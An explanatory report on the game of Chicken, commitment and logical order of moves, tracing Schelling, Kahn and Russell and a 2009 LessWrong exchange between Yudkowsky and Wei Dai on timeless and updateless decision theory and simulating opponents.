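# Who moves first when players predict each other's reasoning: Chicken, early commitment and the missing order of moves

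## Chicken, commitment and decisions linked by shared reasoning

Chicken is a two-player game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves is the "chicken". Each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight, they both get their worst outcome. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, use the game to model nuclear confrontation and, under the name Hawk-Dove, animals contesting food or territory.

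In Chicken, a driver who settles on going straight before the other has decided, and lets the other see it, wins. Ordinarily this is the driver who decides earlier in time. But a player can sometimes predict a decision before it happens, by knowing how the other thinks or, when the players are computer programs, by running the other's code. A choice on Tuesday can then affect a choice on Monday, because the player choosing on Monday predicted it. If both players predict each other, and each wants their own choice to shape the other's, it is unclear what going first means. This problem came up in an online exchange in 2009.

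### The game in numbers

The payoffs below measure how much each driver values each outcome. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and calculations based on them are this report's own unless a source is named.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, describes the idea as a principle of "no regrets". It is an equilibrium for A to go straight and B to swerve, because A already has the best payoff in the table and B would get -10 instead of -1 by going straight. The same is true with the roles reversed. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could go straight and get 1 instead of 0. Both going straight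 is not one either, because either driver could swerve and get -1 instead of -10.

In the remaining equilibrium, each driver goes straight with some probability p. Going straight gives 1 with probability 1 - p and -10 with probability p, an average of 1 - 11p. Swerving gives 0 or -1, an average of -p. A driver is willing to randomize only if the two averages are equal, so 1 - 11p = -p and p = 1/10. Each driver then averages -0.1. Both swerve 81% of the time, each driver wins 9% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time.

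This is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which identically placed players use the same strategy. It is a poor one, since two drivers who could trust each other to swerve would each get 0. A worse crash raises the average payoff in this equilibrium. If a crash gives each driver -C instead of -10, the same algebra gives p = 1/C and an average of -1/C, so with a crash at -1,000 the drivers almost never go straight and on average lose almost nothing.

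The two lopsided equilibria avoid the crash. But A and B have symmetric payoffs, so the table doesn't determine which of them wins, and each driver has a motive to settle it in their own favor.

### Leaders, followers and commitment

One such difference is the order of moves. Suppose A, the leader, moves first, and B, the follower, sees that move before choosing. Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and using the result to work out the one before it. If A goes straight, B gets -1 by swerving and -10 by going straight, so B swerves. If A swerves, B gets 0 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so B goes straight. A can foresee both replies, so A expects 1 from going straight and -1 from swerving. A therefore goes straight and finishes 2 points ahead of B.

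On a real road, neither driver leads in this sense, because both can change course until the last second. A can announce that it will go straight, but B knows that if B also kept straight, A would rather swerve for -1 than crash for -10. A can become the leader by making a commitment, which means removing some of its own later options. The standard example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. B sees that A can no longer swerve, so B's best choice is to swerve and take -1, which gives A 1.

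Throwing out the steering wheel helps A only if B sees it. If B doesn't know the wheel is gone and keeps playing the mixed equilibrium, A wins nine times in ten and crashes once in ten, for an average payoff of -0.1. A could have expected the same average with the wheel still on, but the chance of a crash has risen from 1% to 10%. If B has meanwhile thrown out the wheel too, both drivers get -10.

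Commitment can also help the player who moves last. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, takes an example from Edward McClennen in which Row first chooses whether to play D, and Column then chooses whether to play U. If neither plays these moves, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If only Column plays U, Row gets 1 and Column gets 4. If only Row plays D, Row gets 3 and Column gets 1. If Row plays D and Column plays U, each gets 2. Column does better with U whatever Row has done, so by backward induction Row expects U and plays D, and both get 2. If Column could give up U beforehand, Row would get 4 by not playing D and only 3 by playing it, so Row would not play D and Column would get 3. Giving up U would help Column because Row's choice depends on predicting Column's later move, and the commitment changes that prediction.

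The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out much of this for bargaining long before, writing in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. But Schelling noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the device works only if the third party is hard to reach or persuade.

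He then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make a promise absolutely binding. The first party to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. If they bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale at any price. Being unable to receive messages can then be an advantage, provided the other party knows about it, because a commitment cannot deter someone who never hears of it.

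### Where the steering wheel came from

Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself. His 1956 essay opens with a situation close to Chicken, though neither driver throws away a steering wheel. Two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, and one has to back up.

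The philosopher Bertrand Russell brought the teenage game of Chicken into the nuclear debate in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, first published in 1959. He described two very fast cars on a long straight road with a white line down the middle, and compared the game to the "brinkmanship" of the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles. He complained that people call the game decadent when boys risk their own lives in it, but credit statesmen with wisdom and courage for risking hundreds of millions of other lives. He did not suggest a way to win.

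The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described throwing away the steering wheel in *On Escalation* (1965). A review in The New York Review of Books quoted his definition of escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". The Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* reprints the passage, in which a skilful player gets into the car drunk, tosses out whisky bottles so that everybody knows it, wears very dark glasses and, once the car is at speed, "takes the steering wheel and throws it out the window". Kahn added that the opponent must be watching and must not be doing the same thing at that moment. These two conditions correspond to Schelling's difficulties with the mail. Of these three writers, Kahn has the best claim to the image. He may have used it before 1965, as he had already published books on nuclear war in 1960 and 1962.

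### Decisions that match without a signal

In the examples so far, one player learned of the other's choice from something visible, such as a missing wheel or a signed letter. A player's choice can also be predicted, and the best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. She has already left when the agent chooses whether to take box B alone or both boxes.

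If the predictor errs equally often in both directions, people who take only box B average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. Yet there is a strong argument for taking both, because the choice can't change what the predictor put in box B yesterday. If box B is full, taking both brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. An agent who follows causal decision theory takes both for this reason, since the theory counts only what an act causes.

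Yudkowsky points out that a causal reasoner who can make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor acts should resolve to take one box, because the resolution causes the predictor to fill that box. Causal decision theory therefore recommends commitment in Newcomb's problem much as it does in Chicken, but it recommends taking both boxes to anyone who failed to commit in time.

Defenders of the theory reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational agent who goes home with $1,000 has made no mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a choice, not a way of thinking, so anybody who will predictably take one box gets the million. This answers the charge that the problem is rigged in favour of one theory, but it does not show that giving up $1,000 is sensible once the boxes are full, and philosophers remain divided. The question of who moves first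 does not depend on which side is right about rationality, only on the prediction correlating with the choice, which both accept.

The connection is tighter between two copies of one program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. In one version, an agent plays against her psychological twin, and they sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A causal reasoner notes that her choice doesn't affect her twin's and that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

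But if both players are the same deterministic program with the same input, they must make the same choice. The only possible results are then $1,000,000 each if they cooperate or $1,000 each if they defect, so an agent who takes this into account cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such players to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both display 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, with no signal between them. The players' decisions are correlated, meaning that they tend to match because they come from the same reasoning. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the second copy of the agent's reasoning in the predictor's head.

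Not every correlation works this way. In one hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, cancer. Smokers get cancer far more often, but refraining does not remove the lesion. An agent who chose the action that would be the best news about herself, as evidential decision theory roughly recommends, would refrain for no benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is that a predictor models the agent's decision and a lesion does not. This distinction is clear for exact copies. For two people who merely think alike, it is a matter of degree and much harder to measure, because a rough model of an opponent weakens the connection between the decisions without quite breaking it.

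### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's attempt to turn this into a rule. The agent treats her decision as the output of a computation that may occur in several places, and chooses as if she were setting that output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A causal reasoner, by contrast, considers only the effects of her physical act and holds everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the TDT agent sets both her own action and the predictor's forecast, so she takes one box. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, she sets both players' moves, so she cooperates. She still smokes in the lesion case, where no copy of her decision causes the cancer. Functional decision theory, the subject of the 2017 paper, is a later, similar theory.

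In Chicken the two questions have very different answers. Suppose the same program drives both cars, cannot tell which car it is in, and goes straight with probability p, with each copy randomizing independently. Each copy wins as often as it loses, so wins and losses cancel and only crashes affect the average payoff, which is -10p². The best value of p is therefore zero, and two TDT copies both swerve and get 0 each. Mutual swerving is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who changed strategy alone would gain by going straight, but a copy cannot change alone. The program would not have this reason to swerve against a driver whose reasoning was unrelated to its own.

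Wei Dai, another participant in these online discussions, proposed a related theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). It treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X, consisting of its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. For each possible Y, the agent should consider what would happen if S returned Y on input X, both in every program that calls S and in every program containing another routine that is logically bound to give the same answer. It then returns the output with the best expected result over all the programs it cares about. This resembles TDT, but the agent does not first discard the possibilities that its input has ruled out, which is why the proposal was later named updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, that looked best before certain information arrived, even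 after it learns that information.

Dai's example is a bet known as Counterfactual Mugging. An agent starts with $100 and somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, a being called Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega adds $10,000 to the agent's balance, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves $100 either way. If the coin comes up heads, a causal reasoner keeps the $100, because paying would only lose it. An agent who reasons about every copy of her decision also keeps it if she has first ruled out the tails branch because it did not happen. An updateless agent pays, because it chooses the policy with the higher average across both branches.

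Updateless decision theory thus differs from causal decision theory in two ways. It counts what follows logically from a decision as well as what the act causes, and it judges the decision as part of a policy, as it would look before the agent learned anything new. The agent therefore needs some way to estimate what other programs would do if S gave an answer that it may not give. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that makes these estimates, but called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem. This gap matters a good deal in Chicken, where the other program is a rival driver trying to make the same kind of estimate about S.

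### First by the clock and logically first

A player moves logically first when the other player's decision depends on a prediction of their choice and not the reverse, even if they act later in time. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts a day before the agent, but the agent moves logically first because the contents of box B depend on a forecast of the agent's choice, while the agent has no forecast of the predictor's choice to react to. Some writers call this kind of ordering logical time.

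The same thing can happen in Chicken. Suppose two players program driverless cars for a race on Wednesday. A locks in a setting on Monday, after consulting a perfectly reliable forecast of what B will choose on Tuesday. B knows that A has the forecast, but has no forecast of A and never learns A's setting. A's best plan is to do the opposite of what the forecast shows. So if B is going to choose straight, A has already locked in a swerve and B gets 1, but if B is going to swerve, A has already locked in straight and B gets -1. A TDT agent in B's position treats her decision as settling the forecast too, so she chooses straight. A loses despite moving earlier, because B's decision comes first in the logical order.

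A causal reasoner in B's seat might not get that payoff. She treats Monday's setting as fixed and chooses the best response to what she believes it is. If she believes that A locked in a swerve, she goes straight, and her belief is correct. If she believes that A locked in straight, she swerves, and her belief is again correct, because A had a forecast that she would swerve and acted on it. Either outcome is possible, depending on the belief she starts with.

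B is logically first in this example because only A has a forecast. If B had an equally good forecast of A, each driver's decision would depend on a prediction of the other's. By the definition, neither driver would be logically first.

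## The argument that neither player can move first

The exchange took place in August 2009, in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai had asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't said earlier that his theory (TDT) was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the output of a known computation, such as the product of two large numbers nobody has multiplied yet. Yudkowsky answered with a quick list of the ideas a reader would need to rebuild TDT.

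In that list, the agent draws a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and adds a point for the output of her own decision procedure. Arrows run from this point to her act and to every prediction of it. To evaluate an option, she sets the point to that option and works out what follows, holding fixed whatever doesn't depend on it. Such graphs must not contain loops. The graph for Newcomb's problem has none, because the agent doesn't predict the predictor. But if two drivers in Chicken predict each other, one arrow runs from A's decision to B's and another from B's to A's, and the method can't start until somebody removes one of them. Yudkowsky listed "computations dependent on other computations" among the things the theory could not yet handle properly, though the post did not mention Chicken.

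### Dai's game with three programs

Dai then posted a game in which, he said, TDT clearly loses. A host called Omega has built two programs that run TDT and cannot rewrite themselves. One's goal is paperclips and the other's is staples, so neither gives any weight to the other's payoff. A designer who knows how they work submits a third program, and Omega shows its source code to the first two. Omega picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either which opponent it has. If both cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

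Suppose the designer submits a program that follows causal decision theory. It will defect, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the opponent does. A TDT program in the draw has an even chance of facing the other TDT program or the causal one. If it cooperates, the other TDT program does too, so it gets 5 against that program and 0 against the causal one, an average of 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and the causal program gets 6. If the designer submits a TDT program instead, all three cooperate and hers gets 5. Dai argued that she should therefore submit the causal program, whichever theory she follows herself.

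Dai was attacking Yudkowsky's claim that TDT is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who follows it has no reason to rewrite herself to follow something else, as long as her payoff depends on her decisions and not on the algorithm behind them. Dai pointed out that a TDT agent who had to play this game in person, with enough at stake, would turn herself into something that defects. Yudkowsky replied that the game lies outside his class of problems, because Omega's programs respond to how the submitted program's decision depends on theirs. This reply preserves the claim, but only by excluding players who respond to each other's reasoning, and those are the players for whom the order of moves is unclear.

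He also asked Dai what would happen if the TDT programs defected whenever the designer submitted a causal program. She chose that program because she expected them to cooperate anyway. If they defect, it gets 1, and she would have done better to submit a TDT program, which earns 5. Defecting also lowers the score of each of Omega's programs from 2.5 to 1. But if the designer foresees this punishment, she submits a TDT program and they never have to carry it out.

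The table uses Dai's payoffs, though he did not lay them out this way. Each cell gives the submitted program's average payoff when it plays, followed by the average payoff for one of Omega's programs.

| | Omega's programs cooperate regardless | Omega's programs defect if the submission is causal |
|---|---|---|
| Designer submits a causal program | 6, 2.5 | 1, 1 |
| Designer submits a TDT program | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

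The game has two equilibria. In one, the designer submits a causal program and the others put up with it. In the other, the others would punish a causal program, so she submits a TDT program. Dai agreed that there were at least two equilibria and asked for a way to choose between them.

Backward induction would choose the equilibrium that pays 6 and 2.5. The designer moves first in time, and once she has submitted her causal program, Omega's programs only lower their own payoff by defecting. But she picks her program by predicting their response, so her choice depends on theirs as much as theirs depends on hers. Yudkowsky called "who acts first" in timeless negotiations an open problem. Dai conceded that with timeless agents "we can't do backwards induction using the physical order of decisions". He said such players needed a logical order instead, and suggested that it might come from the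 ability to simulate the other player.

Dai also tried changing the rules to make the order clearer. In one version, the designer plays in person. Omega's programs read her source code and make their moves, and she sees those moves before making hers. If she follows causal decision theory, she defects, and the programs predict this but still cooperate. A designer who runs TDT would therefore like to rewrite herself as a causal agent before the game starts. The programs could deter her by committing to defect against anyone who does this, and she could deter them from making that commitment by committing to rewrite herself anyway. Dai thought that whoever moves logically first would win, but in this game everyone seemed to move at the same time in the logical sense.

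Yudkowsky doubted that the rewriting added anything, because whatever made a TDT agent want to become a defector should make her defect without any rewriting. Dai replied that Omega's programs can't single out a rewritten agent for punishment if she looks the same as one who was causal from the start.

### Yudkowsky's argument in steps

Yudkowsky makes the argument about Chicken in a couple of sentences of his reply to the suggestion about simulation.

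1. In Chicken, moving logically second is a disadvantage, because it lets the other driver always throw the steering wheel out of the window and get away with it.
2. Each driver therefore wants to move logically first.
3. They can't both be first, and they both want it equally, so neither will be.
4. Whatever resolves the game, then, is not a fixed global order of decisions.

Yudkowsky wrote that the shared wish "argues strongly" for this conclusion, which is weaker than a proof. He didn't say that the two drivers can't both be first, but this follows from what "logically first" means.

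With the payoffs used here, moving second in Chicken is a disadvantage. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the first player gets 1.1 more and the second gets 0.9 less. A commenter called RickJS objected that driver A might throw out the wheel and then see B's wheel in the air too. This is a good objection to relying on who acts first in time, and Schelling's bargainers have the same problem with their letters. It doesn't apply if A is logically first, because B's decision then depends on A's.

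Yudkowsky at first made the broader claim that moving second always seemed to be a disadvantage, and he asked for counterexamples. Other commenters offered rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who knows the opponent's move can always beat it, and warfare, in which it helps to know the enemy's plan while hiding one's own. Both are good counterexamples, so the argument applies to Chicken and similar games, but not to logical order in general. Even in Chicken, it works only if the driver who moves second gives way to a commitment, and she might have a policy of refusing.

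It does follow that each driver wants to be first, but that alone doesn't give either of them a reason to try. If both try by throwing out their wheels, each gets -10, so whether a driver should try depends on whether the other will too.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that neither driver can be first because both want to be. Two runners can both want to win a race, and usually one of them does. For the shared wish to matter, the drivers' reasoning has to be the only thing that could settle the order, and it has to be the same on both sides. Suppose the same program drives both cars with the same information. If the program in A's car could correctly conclude that it was logically first, so could the program in B's car. Each decision would then both depend on the other and not depend on it, which is a contradiction, so neither is first. The argument works for identical players,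 but the result follows from their symmetry and would hold whatever they wanted. Two identical programs can't be ordered in rock-paper-scissors either, where each would rather be second.

This reasoning does not apply if the players differ. In the race between driverless cars described earlier, B was logically first because A had a forecast of B but B had none of A. A may have wanted to be first just as much, but that did not change the order.

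A trivial difference between the drivers can sometimes replace an order of moves, even if they reason identically. Suppose one car is red and the other blue, both drivers can see this, and both run a program that goes straight in the red car and swerves in the blue one. They never crash, and neither driver could gain by changing its move alone. A copy that is equally likely to be in either car averages 0, the same as if both always swerved, but in that case either driver could gain by going straight instead.

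But a program favoring the blue car would work just as well. If the owners write their programs separately, each would prefer the rule that favors their own car, and if both install their preferred rule, the cars crash. Choosing between the rules is therefore another game of Chicken. A difference between the players makes an order of moves possible, but it doesn't necessarily determine which order to use.

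Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore applies only to a "fixed global" order in the strict sense, one that ranks every pair of players. If identical drivers are tied, no such order exists. The conclusion doesn't rule out an order that ranks only players who differ in some relevant way and leaves the others tied, much as a family tree puts a mother before her daughter but doesn't rank two cousins.

Yudkowsky did not say what should replace the order of moves. A follow-up comment suggested that the drivers might randomize, as players do in games with simultaneous choices, but did not develop the idea.

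### Drivers who sometimes match

Two copies that independently go straight with probability p get an average payoff of -10p², as before, so they do best to always swerve. Most pairs of players, however, fall somewhere between identical and unrelated.

Having the random choices match as well makes little difference here. Schwarz (2008), a philosopher, blogged about a similar case in which a player and her duplicate choose between two options, each the better reply to the other. A reader pointed out that if the duplicates' coins also land the same way, tossing a coin can't get them to choose differently. In Chicken, matching coins would lower the average from -10p² to -10p for any p between 0 and 1, but the average would still be highest when p is zero.

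Schwarz thought the main problem was that each option undermines itself. Once a player settles on one option, she can be certain that her duplicate has too, and then the other option looks better. Likewise, a driver in Chicken who decides to swerve knows that her copy will swerve, so going straight looks like a safe way to win. A TDT agent isn't tempted to switch, because her copy would go straight too.

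Now suppose the match is imperfect, so that the other driver copies a driver's choice with probability c and otherwise swerves. Going straight then gives -10 with probability c and 1 with probability 1 - c, an average of 1 - 11c. Swerving gives 0, because the other driver swerves either way. Going straight is therefore better when c is below 1/11, or about 9%. It averages 0.45 at c = 1/20 and -1.2 at c = 1/5.

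The threshold depends on what the other driver does when not copying:

- If that driver instead goes straight 1 time in 20, going straight beats swerving only when c is below 1/21. If the figure is 1 time in 10, as in the mixed equilibrium, going straight never pays for any c above zero.
- If that driver instead predicts the choice and gives the best reply to it, swerving is no longer safe, because the reply to a swerve is to go straight. Swerving then averages -(1 - c), and going straight is better whenever c is below 1/6. Between 1/11 and 1/6, going straight loses on average, but swerving loses more.

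The threshold also depends on how bad a crash is. If a crash means a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, and the other driver swerves when not copying, the threshold falls from 1/11 to 1/1001.

These calculations make the large assumption that c is known. In the 2009 thread, Dai complained that the others talked confidently about agents using logical correlations when nobody could even say what probability to give an unproved mathematical statement. He asked how anyone would calculate the correlation between two agents, except in simple cases where they are identical or easily proven equivalent. Yudkowsky thought that people use such correlations all the time, apparently to good effect, but he agreed that he had no good formal theory of them. In Chicken, a driver who thinks that c is 1/20 expects to gain 0.45 by going straight, but if c is really 1/5, he loses 1.2 on average.

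### Unusual reasons

A low c means that the other driver is unlikely to reach the same decision by the same reasoning. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility in his first reply to Dai, before he gave the argument about Chicken. He thought that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma might defect while the other still cooperated, if she acted for "unusual reasons". He added that the conditions for this were much harder to meet than Dai's comments implied, because people can't all act on unusual reasons and end up doing the same thing.

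Yudkowsky put the argument in terms of groups. Suppose that a small group of players all decide alike, but independently of a much larger population that cooperates. With Dai's payoffs, a group member who cooperates gets 5. If the group makes up a share s of her possible opponents and its members defect, she gets 1 against another member and 6 against anyone else, an average of 6 - 5s. Defecting is therefore better for her when s is below 1/5. But Yudkowsky noted that if the population consists entirely of small groups that all reason this way, they form one large group. Everyone then defects and gets 1.

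The threshold of 1/11 in Chicken has the same flaw. If two drivers each estimate that c is 1/20, which is below the threshold, and therefore go straight, they crash. Their estimate may have been right about how they would have decided before either thought of this argument. But the argument takes only simple arithmetic, and a driver who can do it should expect the other driver to do it too. The argument can work only for a driver who has good reason to think that the other won't use it.

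Yudkowsky argued that drivers can't break the correlation by deliberately acting at random, because the reasoning for doing so is clear and others in the same position will do it too. In Chicken, two drivers who both randomize for this reason do worse than if both had swerved. He suggested that a lack of correlation might be a "nonrenewable resource", which players could use up but not create, and that designers of AI systems should be careful not to waste it.

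The argument also applies to the designer in Dai's game. Yudkowsky compared her causal program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it, for "defect". The cardboard goes logically first because it can't respond to anything. But it can't adapt to more complicated situations either, and winning doesn't make it rational. A piece of cardboard marked "only take box B" would also win, beating a causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky argued that the designer wrote "D" because she expected Omega's programs to cooperate in response, so her decision depended on her prediction of theirs. In his view, she was assuming that her choice came logically first, which was the point in dispute.

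The objection is strong against a designer who chooses her program strategically, but sometimes nobody chooses the program. A commenter called cousin_it imagined a large population of TDT agents in which a child named Bob is born with a random mutation that makes him a causal reasoner. His neighbors can't tell that he is different, so they cooperate with him in Prisoner's Dilemmas while he defects. With Dai's payoffs, he gets 6 each time, while they get 5 when they play each other. A threat to punish causal reasoners can't deter a mutation. Bob moves logically first because he really does differ from his neighbors, so an argument from symmetry doesn't apply to him.

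Cousin_it asked what would keep the number of Bobs small. If they make up a share q of a large population, a TDT agent who cooperates averages 5(1 - q), and a causal agent like Bob averages 6 - 5q, which is always 1 more. The TDT agents would get only 1 each if they all defected, so they keep cooperating until q reaches 4/5. If higher payoffs meant more children, the Bobs would spread up to that point. Beyond it, everyone would defect and get 1, so the Bobs would no longer have an advantage.

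A strategic designer could try to pass her program off as a Bob. Dai thought this could work if everyone knew that Omega mostly picks players who were causal reasoners from the start, because Omega's programs would then have little reason to suspect a trick. Another commenter replied that others could still infer that a player who looks like a Bob is probably part of such a plot. The disguise protects players less as more of them use it, which limits the chances to move first this way. How well it works therefore depends on the proportion of genuine Bobs, which no one can work out by reasoning about the game alone.

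In the comment that contains the argument about Chicken, Yudkowsky said that civilizations whose values come from biological evolution might be able to move logically first through "crazy reasoning". When Dai suggested that a lack of computing power might count as crazy, Yudkowsky said he meant something much crazier, along the lines of "This doesn't follow, but I'm going to believe it anyway!" The craziness also has to come before any calculation that it would help. A driver who decides to be crazy because crazy drivers win has an ordinary reason, and the other driver can find it too. Herman Kahn's drunken player in dark glasses isn't crazy by this standard, because he acts that way in order to win. Yudkowsky offered no model of how crazy reasoning would work and said that it was far too dangerous to try in real life.

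More than a decade later, Dai still considered his game a serious puzzle. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that it shows a causal agent doesn't necessarily want to become more like an updateless one, seemingly for good reason, and asked on what basis anyone could then call updateless decision theory (UDT) a clear advance. The comparison with cardboard explains why a causal agent can win without being more rational, but it is only a partial answer because it gives an agent who is already winning no reason to change.

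## Letting the power to simulate the other player set the order

After conceding that the time of each decision couldn't determine the order of moves for timeless agents, Dai suggested ordering their decisions by who can simulate whom. Suppose A has trustworthy information about B's source code and can work out what B will do, either by running the code or by analyzing it with reliable shortcuts, but B can't do the same to A. A has already computed B's choice by the time it decides, so it can only respond to that choice. B therefore moves logically first, since it can treat A's choice as a response to its own.

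The race between driverless cars had the same structure, except that A made a forecast instead of running a simulation. B could foresee that A would give way, so B went straight and won. Under Dai's rule, therefore, the driver with less computing power wins at Chicken.

B can foresee A's replies without being able to simulate A, which may seem odd, as a commenter noted about a related case. B needs to know only that A can simulate B and will choose the best reply to the result. If B doesn't know about the simulation and plays the mixed equilibrium, and A can foresee even how B's randomizing will turn out, A averages 0.8 and B averages -0.8. The ability to simulate B therefore helps A only until B learns of it, after which it hurts A.

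### Whether a rational agent could regret computing power

Yudkowsky did not think rational players should end up like this. He held that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power or more knowledge, because it can always compute less or follow the strategy it would have followed if it knew less. An agent with such regrets would want to change itself, which he took as a sure sign of reflective inconsistency.

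Dai doubted that A can always use less of its power. If A follows TDT, A's decision to hold back may be correlated with B's decision to hold back, so A gains no advantage. B may also distrust A, since B can't simulate A to check. A player who lacks the power and whose opponent knows it has neither problem.

Yudkowsky called computing power a red herring, since a simple game takes very little of it to analyze. In his view, the players are fighting over whose decision depends on whose (the logical structure), not over who runs out of computing power first. He thought it would be odd for agents to compete at being stupider. A player too weak to follow even this reasoning can't use TDT at all. When Dai asked why TDT leads to "stupid winners", Yudkowsky replied that nobody had shown to his satisfaction that it does.

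Such a competition would be odd but is easy to construct. Suppose each driver can simulate the other and can destroy its own simulator in full view before they play. If only one driver does this, it becomes logically first under Dai's rule and wins. If both do, they play ordinary Chicken and average -0.1 each in the symmetric equilibrium. Dai's rule doesn't cover two drivers who both keep their simulators, so suppose they both swerve.

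| | B keeps the simulator | B destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the simulator | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| A destroys it | 1, -1 | -0.1, -0.1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each driver does better by destroying their own simulator, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept theirs. Two causal reasoners destroy their simulators and get -0.1 each, while two TDT copies keep them and get 0.

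The example also shows the flaw in the argument from using less. B responds to what it believes A can compute, so B still goes straight even if A secretly leaves the simulator off.

More power can hurt both players too. Dai imagined two players who reason alike but not identically and who play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, with the second player seeing the first player's move before choosing. An updateless second player doesn't let this observation break the correlation between them, so it may still cooperate. But if it is powerful enough to simulate the first player, it can also compute the move. It then has no uncertainty about the move, so Dai argued that no correlation remains either, and the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects as well. With the payoffs from Dai's earlier game, each gets 1 instead of 5.

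Another participant asked why the second player would put itself in this position. Dai answered that, in his theory, it has no choice, because the mathematical intuition subroutine determines whether to run the simulation and the agent doesn't optimize how that subroutine works. He added the case to his list of unsolved problems, and a closely related problem later became known as Agent Simulates Predictor.

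### Games that favor the stronger reasoner

The commenter who offered warfare as a counterexample complained that moving second looked bad only because people kept choosing examples where it was. The commenter also cited price negotiation, where a buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a figure first. The commenter thought the party with more knowledge or more at stake, usually the seller, often ends up going first.

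Dai agreed. His rule has the more powerful reasoner move second in these games and in rock-paper-scissors, where moving second is better. So the complaint that stupid players win is about Chicken and similar games, not the rule itself. A rule for ordering decisions can be correct even if the order is sometimes bad for the smarter player.

One objection is that a player of rock-paper-scissors could move logically first by adopting a rule, such as "rock if you play scissors", and then simulating the opponent. But the opponent might choose a move by taking the first googolplex digits of pi and finding the remainder after division by 3. If only the opponent can compute this, the player can't use the rule, so the power to simulate the other player still decides who wins.

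If neither side has private information or a source of randomness, the side with more computing power may always win this game. To see what would happen with equal computing power, one participant proposed a tournament between programs that could read each other's source code. Each program would have exactly 100 million ticks of computing time and no random function, and it would lose 2 points if it halted without choosing a move.

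The proposed answer was SHA-512, a standard function that turns any input into a number that looks random. The program starts from an arbitrary number and applies the function repeatedly, each time to the previous result, until its time has almost run out. Its move is the remainder when the last number is divided by 3. The opponent can read this in the source code, but repeating the calculation would take nearly all its time and leave too little to respond. This assumes that there is no shortcut for applying the function many times. A commenter cited a proof that such a shortcut would also make it faster to find two inputs with the same output, which a good function of this kind should make very hard.

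The same method doesn't help in Chicken. A player of rock-paper-scissors wants to hide its move, but a driver who intends to go straight wants the other driver to know. The best program for making this known is a single line, "go straight", which any opponent can read in a few ticks. It beats every opponent that reads it and gives the best reply, but it crashes into a copy of itself. Equal budgets give the players of rock-paper-scissors equal chances, but they don't settle which driver moves first in Chicken.

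### Omniscience as a handicap

A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that God would lose to you at Chicken. You commit to going straight, and God sees this and has to swerve.

The political scientist Steven Brams had studied this idea decades earlier in *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007, first published in 1983), which uses game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would act differently from ordinary people. One chapter, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, deals with a being who can predict a human player's choice. In Chicken, the human goes straight and gets the best outcome, while the being swerves and gets the second worst. This result is guaranteed only if the being is omniscient and the human knows it.

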